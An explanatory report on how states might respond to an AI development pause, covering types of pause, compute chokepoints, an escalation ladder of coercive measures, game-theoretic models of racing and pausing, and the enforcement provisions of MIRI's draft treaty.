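# How great powers might respond to an AI pause: diplomacy, economic coercion and military force

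## What an AI pause would involve and how other states could respond

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt or cap that a government imposes on artificial intelligence development beyond a stated level. Supporters think AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and they want time for safety research and law-making. Opponents mostly respond by asking what other countries would do if one paused. Those countries might pause too, continue development, or try to force the pausing country to resume, and the pausing country might try to force them to stop. As of early December 2026, no government had tested this by imposing a pause.

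A company pause is smaller in scope, because a developer delays only its own work. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced one on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) overstates this as a halt to the development of the company's most advanced models. Smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A government's pause would be similarly difficult to describe accurately, because a great deal depends on which activity stops.

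### Kinds of pause

A unilateral pause binds one state but not its rivals. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An American pause much longer than that would forfeit the lead if Chinese developers kept up their speed. They might slow down, however, because followers learn from the leader's published work and imitate its models, and a pause would leave them with less new material.

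A conditional pause depends on what other states do. A government can promise to stop as soon as named rivals stop, which risks little but changes nothing if they refuse. Or it can stop at once and announce that it will resume in, say, six months unless the rivals have joined, giving up part of its lead to appear sincere. Under a multilateral pause, several states agree to stop together, and any state that stays outside and continues development is a holdout. Members then have to worry about holdouts and about whether other members are complying.

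Whoever adopts it, a pause on training runs would most simply take the form of a limit on computation. The total, C, is the number of chips N, times the operations r that each sustains per second, times the length of the run t in seconds:

C = N × r × t

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, performs roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would end this training run after 29 days. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report runs above that level. Capping computation is attractive because an inspector who can count the chips and read the electricity meter can estimate the most computation a run could use without seeing any code. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive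 every year unless research stops as well.

A pause could instead limit what models can do. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he would also bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their newest models to train successors. These limits target the danger more directly, but a foreign government cannot check them by satellite and would need test results from inside the company.

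A halt to chip production would be easy to observe because few factories make the most advanced chips, but it would take effect slowly because the chips already in data centres would keep working. It would also deprive buyers everywhere, including in states that never agreed to a pause, so it would probably provoke the widest opposition. Companies could get around a ban on building data centres by building them abroad. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November President Trump announced penalties for American companies that do so. He wants them built at home, but a government pausing AI would need much the same rule. Research is the hardest to stop, because much of it needs only skilled people and modest machines, and outsiders have little to observe.

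### Three directions of pressure

Pausing states may press holdouts to join. Holdouts, or partners who are harmed by the pause, may press a pausing state to resume. Members of a multilateral pause may also press a fellow member they suspect of cheating. These three kinds of pressure are easy to confuse because the same tool, such as refusing to sell a vital component, can be used for all of them, but it has to achieve something quite different in each case.

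A holdout never agreed to pause, so it has broken no promise. It believes that continuing is in its interest, and the pressure has to outweigh whatever it expects to gain from advanced AI, which may be a great deal. If the pausing states use or threaten economic harm to change the holdout's policy, that is economic coercion. They may settle for denial, which means withholding goods or technology so that the holdout cannot continue, whether or not it agrees to stop.

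Denial would not work against a pausing state, because other states cannot make a country train AI models by withholding things from it. They could only coerce or persuade it. It is also less clear which states would try. A direct rival has the weakest motive, because its competitor's halt gives it extra time. Customers and allies that rely on the pausing state's chips, models or military strength have more reason to object.

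If members of a pause agreement suspect another member of cheating, they can cite the agreement and ask for something much smaller than a change of policy, such as an inspection. But they may not have long to act. That depends on the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to go from permitted activity to a forbidden capability once it decided to cheat. Protest and sanctions have a chance to work if the breakout time is two years, but if it is two months, members who believe the state is cheating may conclude that only sabotage or force would stop it in time.

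Much of the current pressure over AI fits none of these three cases. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, most recently through a rule of 16 November 2026, which China's foreign ministry condemned as a typical case of economic coercion, according to CNN's Japanese-language report *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Washington wants to stay ahead in AI, and is neither asking China to pause nor planning to pause itself. In the terms used here, the rule is denial intended to keep a lead in a race, so China's anger at it is only a rough guide to how China would respond to a request to pause.

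### The instruments, from mild to severe

1. Protest: a government objects in public or through its diplomats.
2. Offers: it promises money, market access, safety technology or a share in the benefits of AI in return for a change of course.
3. Diplomatic isolation: it suspends talks, expels diplomats or keeps the target out of international bodies.
4. Tariffs and import bans: it makes the target's goods dearer or shuts them out.
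5. Export controls: it requires a licence for chips, machines, software or minerals, and then refuses the licence.
6. Financial sanctions: it freezes assets, cuts banks off from its currency and may punish third parties who go on trading with the target.
7. Sabotage: its agents secretly damage code, data or equipment, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.
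8. Interdiction and blockade: its ships or aircraft stop deliveries of chips and equipment.
9. Limited strikes: its forces destroy data centres, chip factories or the power stations that supply them.
10. War: the fighting spreads to the target's armed forces and government.

A list of this kind, called an escalation ladder, ranks measures by the harm they do, but states may not use them in that order. A state that dominates a supply chain may impose export controls before making any serious offer, and offers can accompany every other measure. The ranking of sabotage is also debatable. It may cost less than a tariff and leave no one certain who did it, but a victim who does find out may regard it as an attack. A strike on data centres would normally be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than a pre-emptive one, which answers an assault the attacker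 believes to be imminent.

### Why compute gives some states leverage

Algorithms and data cross borders easily, but compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes from specialised chips that must be designed, made and shipped. Several stages of that work are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that whoever controls a stage can cut others off.

| Stage | Main holder | Whom a cut-off would hurt |
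|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | China, and any ally that buys American chips |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nvidia and most other designers, so the United States first |
| Lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands) | TSMC, Samsung and Intel; China already lacks the best machines |
| Refining of rare earths | China | Makers of magnets, motors and precision machinery in the United States, Japan and Europe |

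ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which TSMC needs to make its most advanced chips. Both companies rely on American components or software, and the US government claims the right to require licences for many foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology. The United States therefore controls one stage of chip production outright and can put pressure on two others. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off the American AI industry's supply of chips, for example to enforce a pause, but they would be taking an extraordinary risk because both depend on American military support.

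GZERO Media, a political analysis outlet, attributes the American lead in AI to capital and compute, and rates China ahead in open-source models, power generation and the use of AI in government and industry. Withholding compute is therefore probably the strongest economic measure Washington could take if China refused to join a pause, but it already withholds some. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Even if he is right, the existing restrictions leave Washington with less to threaten, and every restriction gives China another reason to find a substitute.

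China's counterpart is mineral refining. CNN describes the country's control of rare earths and other critical minerals as a near-monopoly. The same report cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States are still about 75% below their level before Beijing imposed controls, despite last year's trade agreement. This lever would work on the United States whether it was pausing AI development or racing ahead, and on Japan and Europe as well. A country with no chokepoint of its own, such as Russia, can protest, sabotage or threaten force, but has far less to withhold.

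All of these measures work slowly. A chip cut-off stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running, and stockpiles similarly delay the effects of a mineral cut-off. If the gap between American and Chinese developers really is only months, a holdout might finish what it is building before the shortage hurts.

### The political position at the end of 2026

The most prominent calls to slow down come from inside the American industry. In September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow their development so that safety work could catch up. In a second essay, on 30 November, he asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. But he rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. OpenAI had recently delayed work of its own. Its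 leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also issued a statement on 30 November, which Phillips (2026) quoted in *Call Me A Radical*. They called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may outstrip people, and they want shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. This is the same holdout problem that states face.

Trump has refused to slow down. In September he and six technology executives signed an accord on internal and external safety audits, but it is voluntary. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he declared that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (AFP, *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*). A day later he announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", but did not give their content or timing. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he also told reporters that "whoever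 wins SI wins", and said afterwards that he could accept moderate rules but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general since an order of 29 September. Trump's positions are less contradictory than they sound, because guardrails on accidents and weapons need not slow anyone down.

Congress may be less patient once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence (in the older sense of AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and to pause other advanced AI work until safety rules exist. But lawmakers have not agreed even on milder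 measures, and overriding a Trump veto of a pause would take two-thirds of each house. A unilateral American pause during his term looks unlikely unless he changes his mind.

Beijing has spoken more favourably about regulation. Xi said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control", and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI, according to the official account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He did not offer in any of these remarks to halt or cap Chinese development. When Amodei proposed in a September essay that the industry slow down, China's commerce ministry dismissed the proposal as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).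 This is the closest a great power has come to answering a proposed slowdown, but it is hard to interpret, because Amodei does not speak for a government and in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The ministry may have objected to the slowdown, to the embargo, or to the pairing of the two.

The US and Chinese governments talk to each other about AI. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, traces an official AI dialogue to a 2023 summit in San Francisco and a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The first exchange under Trump came in September 2026, when delegations at trade consultations also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's 21 September report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Within days, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for warning each other of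 AI incidents. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

It is unclear whether a separate November session took place. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. KJZZ and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* both describe the outcome of the leaders' talks and mention no other AI meeting. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is running. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told Chinese television in early October that he understood it already was, but AFP wrote on 19 November that the leaders still had details to settle. The most specific result of Shenzhen is Bessent's statement that humans will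 always take part in military decisions made with AI, though according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

Bessent has also said that the dialogue aims to avoid misunderstandings, compare ways of testing models before release, keep human judgement in command and give prompt warning of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. None of these measures would slow AI development in either country, but a pause could make use of them all, especially the testing and the warnings.

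### Why the evidence is indirect

No state has yet had to respond to an AI pause, and official statements are weak evidence of how one would. Governments make them partly to bargain. A state willing to join a pause has reason to sound reluctant so that it can win more concessions, and a state that intends to cheat has reason to sound eager.

Each alternative to direct observation has a different weakness. Formal models can show when racing or attacking would be rational, but only given payoffs that the modeller chooses. Earlier moratoria involved real governments, but few of the technologies in question promised their owner a lasting advantage over every rival. Sanctions and military strikes have long statistical records, but these mostly cover strong states acting against much weaker ones, whereas the two main parties here can do each other serious damage. Players in a war game face roughly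 the right situation but lose nothing by a wrong move. The chip dispute involves the relevant countries and goods, with real money at stake, but neither government has asked the other to pause AI development.

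## Formal models of pausing, racing and attacking

A formal model of a conflict consists of players, their options, and a number for how much each player values each outcome. Game theory is the mathematics used to work out what each player should do given what the others might do. Since the modeller chooses the numbers, the results show only what a government would have to believe for pausing, racing or attacking to make sense.

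### The prisoner's dilemma of pausing

The usual objection to a pause is that each state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, because if only one pauses, the other wins the race. So both continue, even though both would have preferred a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects betray each other under questioning when both would have done better to stay silent.

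Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a version of this game for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most mental work. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country is certain to develop AGI first and gains A, while the other gains a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

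The table below uses illustrative values (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 1). State 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| State 1 accelerates | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

State 1 does better by accelerating, whatever State 2 does. It gets 7.4 instead of 6 if State 2 does not accelerate, and 5 instead of 2.6 if State 2 does. The same is true of State 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would each get 6 if neither did.

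This result depends on the danger being fairly small. Once c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 here, a state no longer gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. If c is 3, mutual restraint still gives each state 6, but accelerating alone gives only 5.4. The game is now a coordination game, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same.

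The baseline pace in this model is only slower and more careful development, and a real pause would be harder to sustain. A country that stopped while its rival accelerated might have no chance of being first. In that case x is zero, and the threshold for c rises from 2.4 to 4.

In a longer version of the game, the countries earn something from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both may hold back if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. For this to work, mutual restraint must earn more than a mutual race in the rounds before AGI. AGI must also be unlikely in any given round, because a country that expects the race to end soon has little to fear from later punishment, and each country must be able to detect what the other is doing. These last two conditions favour agreeing on a pause early. Root (2026) analysed another series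 of games for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and similarly concluded that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The argument is that a missile mainly endangers its target, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its developer too. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven explains this in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers.

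There are two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. The contest ends when one of them develops superintelligence. Four variables describe the situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
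- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less the outcome depends on who is ahead.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, relative to a safe win, which counts as 1.

A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so its AI causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and never causes one. Writing s′ for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

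P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

If both sides make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability. If the two are otherwise level and σ is 0.1, the racer wins 82% of the time.

Each state then has two thresholds. If C is below the lower one, it races whatever its rival does, and if C is above the higher one, it pauses whatever its rival does. In between, it copies its rival. The paper's formulas give these values for two states that are level:

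| Assumptions | Always races if C is below | Always pauses if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, losing the race safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. A mutual pause is therefore possible if leaders think the drop from foreign domination to catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to foreign domination. Leaders who think human extinction is far worse than Chinese or American supremacy would easily meet that condition. But a leader who thinks domination by the rival is as bad as extinction has a C of zero, and would race whatever the rival did, despite the 15% risk of catastrophe.

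The two states may also choose differently. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that it gives up by pausing against a racing rival. With the other assumptions in the first row, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Pausing is worthwhile for the frontrunner because it still wins 62% of the time and avoids the risk of causing a catastrophe itself. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses as well. The model does not convert the gap into months, so we cannot use it to determine whether the American lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months, is large enough for this outcome.

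The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. It assumes that if both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, and that this superintelligence is perfectly safe. That fits a delay that lasts until the safety problem is solved, after which two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning the race. Under an indefinite ban, neither state would get superintelligence, and a pause that ended before the safety problem was solved would leave much of the risk in place.

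Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is Western and several years old, and a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring them more benefit than harm.

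### What restraint achieves if the rival continues

In the table above, a state pauses even against a racing rival if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion using a model in which the race is already under way and each player decides when to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe would harm both players equally whoever caused it, the harm reduces the payoffs for waiting and deploying by the same amount, so its size doesn't affect the decision. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

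The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what caution can achieve. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an evenly matched rival races still wins 18% of the time, and the world is then safe, so its caution prevents some catastrophes. In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger. The same is true in the RAND game, where both countries suffer the full loss c once one accelerates, so the other has no reason to hold back, however large c is.

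Tan's assumption seems more accurate for a unilateral pause. A state that stops development will not win the race with a safer system. It may still reduce the danger somewhat, because followers would have less to copy and less pressure to cut corners. But if the rival is determined to continue, these benefits may be small compared with the lead the pausing state gives up. A mutual pause has much better support in the models, because each state's restraint then depends on the other's and both avoid the danger.

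Tan suggests changing the incentives by making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm, or by sharing the winner's prize. No court can make the American or Chinese government pay for a global catastrophe, so sharing is probably more relevant here. It works like lowering W, the winner's advantage, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the C needed for a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. An offer to share the benefits of AI might therefore do as much to persuade a holdout to join a pause as evidence of the technology's dangers would.

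In these models, a state can act against its rival only by racing it. A government that expected to lose the race might prefer to destroy the rival's data centres.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such proposals rest on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions but argue that both are reasons not to race.

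A decisive advantage over China or Russia would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation, which now protects them from attack. It would also have to arrive suddenly, or they could keep pace. But if Beijing believed that an American project was about to achieve this, it would regard the project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project was complete. A full nuclear exchange would be as bad as losing, but a limited attack might not lead to one. China could attack data centres and chip factories with hacking, conventional weapons or, in the extreme case, small nuclear weapons, and hope that Washington would also limit its response. Or it could steal the research. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing produces no lead if the spying works, and that China has a stronger reason to attack if the spying fails.

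They allow three exceptions. The rival may not realise what superintelligence could do, but they say there is then no race. The project may be secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would be very hard to hide. Or the rival may think it has a good chance of winning and prefer to keep racing. In that case the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

The first exception is more plausible than they suggest. A government might start a project because it expects its rival to recognize the stakes in a few years, and there would then be a period when nobody wanted to attack. But that period would not last if the government kept announcing that the winner of the race would dominate the world.

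Katzke and Futerman also argue that racing risks losing control of the AI, and that even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people so much power that it could end American democracy. Given all three dangers, they think each state would rather not race if the other does not. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they believe imperfect inspections would be good enough. The illustrative RAND game with a c of 3 has the same structure but requires 80% confidence, so how good the inspections have to be depends almost entirely on payoffs that nobody can measure.

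The case for attacking depends even more on what leaders believe. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to succeed together, with no realistic way to test them beforehand. The defender could respond with decoys, hidden submarines or even bombs smuggled into the attacker's country. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also think that people who favour racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. If these doubts are justified, a rival has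 much less reason to attack an AI project, and states have less reason to race.

Even if Fearon is right, an attack could still happen. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, notes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, correct or not. To attack, a leader would need to believe that a decisive advantage was possible, that the rival was close to it, and that a strike could set the project back a long way without starting a nuclear war. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because a rival whose nuclear weapons still work can retaliate. MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, would start with covert measures to avoid this problem.

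By the same argument, a state that credibly pauses removes its rival's main reason to attack it. But if it fears a holdout's project enough to have stopped its own, it may now see a reason to attack the holdout. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of such a conflict to make states comply, so enforcement would rarely be necessary. This assumes that holdouts share the belief in decisive advantage and take the threat seriously, which may not be true of a holdout that only wants better software for its factories.

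### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gives is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is becoming stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the idea and emphasises large, rapid shifts in power. AGI could produce such a shift.

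The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real states. A declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes, and the war costs each side 0.1 in each period. The declining state would win today with a probability of 0.7, so war now is worth

2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 tomorrow. A war would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it, so the rising state could keep all of tomorrow's prize without provoking an attack. Even if the rising state gives up all of today's prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0 = 1.0 to the declining state. That is less than the 1.2 it expects from attacking today, so it attacks. The rising state would promise a share of tomorrow's prize to prevent this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

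If the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.5 instead, a war then would be worth 0.4 to it, and the rising state has to offer that much to avoid one. Peace is then worth up to 1.4 to the declining state, so it does not attack. Attacking and keeping the peace are worth the same when its chance tomorrow is 0.3, so it can accept a gradual decline and has reason to attack only if its chance would suddenly fall below that level.

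Now add a pause, which keeps the declining state's chance at 0.7 unless the rising state secretly breaks out, in which case it falls to 0.1 as before. If the pause holds, the rising state has to offer 0.6 tomorrow, and peace is worth up to 1.6. If the rising state breaks out, peace is worth 1.0. With a probability b of breakout, the expected value is

1.6 × (1 − b) + 1.0 × b = 1.6 − 0.6b

This is less than 1.2 only if b is greater than two-thirds. The declining state should therefore accept the pause even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat, as long as it puts the probability below two-thirds.

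The two-thirds figure is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the rising state gives up the whole of today's prize. A smaller concession leaves less room for doubt:

| Declining state's share of today's prize | Attack pays if breakout is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0% |

With a share of 0.6, the declining state gets exactly as much from peace as it could from war, so any suspicion of cheating makes it attack. Generous terms and good inspections can therefore partly replace each other. A government that refuses to let inspectors into its data centres could offer trade concessions or access to its models instead, but it would have to provide them before it became strong enough to withdraw them.

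The cost of war matters just as much. If war costs more than 0.2 per period, the declining state prefers peace even without a pause, because fighting is then worth less than 1.0. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than the whole prize, so a rational leader in this example has little reason to start one unless he thinks he can keep the fighting limited. He is more likely to attack a country without nuclear weapons, and states have attacked such countries' nuclear programmes.

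A strike on data centres would also achieve less than victory does in the example, where the winner keeps everything. The target could rebuild, perhaps underground, and would have a new grievance. A government considering a strike would need to weigh the months it would gain against the retaliation it expects, and it might face the same choice again a year later.

### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state as a single person with stable preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government is also playing a game against its domestic opponents, with a presidential election every four years. A president who would be blamed for losing the race next year, but not for a catastrophe in ten years, may race even if the country as a whole would be better off pausing. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a harm of superintelligence to a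 democracy, but the few officials who would hold that power might see it as a benefit.

Adding more states makes a pause harder to sustain. Suppose a government needs 80% confidence that nobody else is racing, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of complying. The chance that all comply is 81% with two rivals but only 73% with three. Real states would not decide independently, and a few control most of the necessary chips, so this calculation may overstate the problem. But it suggests why the United States and China might want an agreement between themselves to cover other countries.

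A more serious omission is misperception, because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and assess the risks in the same way. In the two-period example, a state that puts the chance of breakout at 70% attacks, even if the true chance is 20% and it would have been much better off at peace. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. A pause would prolong this period and, without inspections to reduce the uncertainty, could give frightened governments more time to make a mistake.

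Finally, the models include very little about the AI itself. The racing games represent loss of control as a single number, and the two-period example leaves it out. Suppose a breakout in that example also carried a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would lower the declining state's payoff by 2, and that attacking first would prevent the catastrophe. Peace after a breakout would then be worth 0.7 instead of 1.0, and attacking would be the better choice once the chance of breakout exceeded 44%, rather than 67%. The same danger should make the rising state less inclined to break out, if it believes the danger is real. If only one government fears losing control, it has a stronger reason to attack, and its rival has no additional reason to hold back.

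## Enforcement measures in draft treaties, bills and negotiating proposals

Supporters of an AI pause have published several plans for what governments should do if other states refuse to pause, with measures ranging from a ban on chip exports to military attacks on data centres. No government has adopted any of these plans, so they are better evidence of what advocates think necessary than of what states would do.

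### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The proposed halt would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades.

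The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, members would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but people could keep using existing models.

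Holdouts would come under pressure from the start, whether or not they were building anything dangerous. Under Article VI, members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell holdouts the chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission from the coalition's technical body to sell holdouts other chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The 28-nanometre process is about 15 years old, so the rule would cover the main processors in most phones and computers. Holdouts could still use the internet to rent monitored chips located in member states, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too.

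A country that joined would keep its chips and could buy more, so even a government that did not fear superintelligence would have a reason to join. Scher and colleagues expect this, together with American and Chinese influence, to bring in almost every other state. They are probably right about countries with no prospect of building frontier AI. A state with its own chip industry, or with nuclear weapons to deter an attack, would be harder to persuade.

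The plan depends on both the United States and China taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, whereas a joint pause might last a couple of years before anyone else did. Denial is much more likely to work in two years than in six months, especially against countries that depend on the coalition for chips.

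### How the draft moves from complaints to force

| Stage | Against a member suspected of cheating | Against a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Normal treatment | It keeps its chips under supervision | Members refuse to sell it AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| Inquiry | It must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer within 5 days; inspectors may follow | Members watch it with satellites and spies and may ask for information |
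| Pressure | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions | Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Last resort | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, attacks on AI hardware and facilities | The same |

Article XI of the draft covers disputes between members. If a member's answer does not settle a complaint, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the member must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

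The actions that Article XII authorises include force. A state would need credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence or about to start, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the operation to annex territory or change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Similar treaties leave all this implicit, but Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think an explicit threat deters better.

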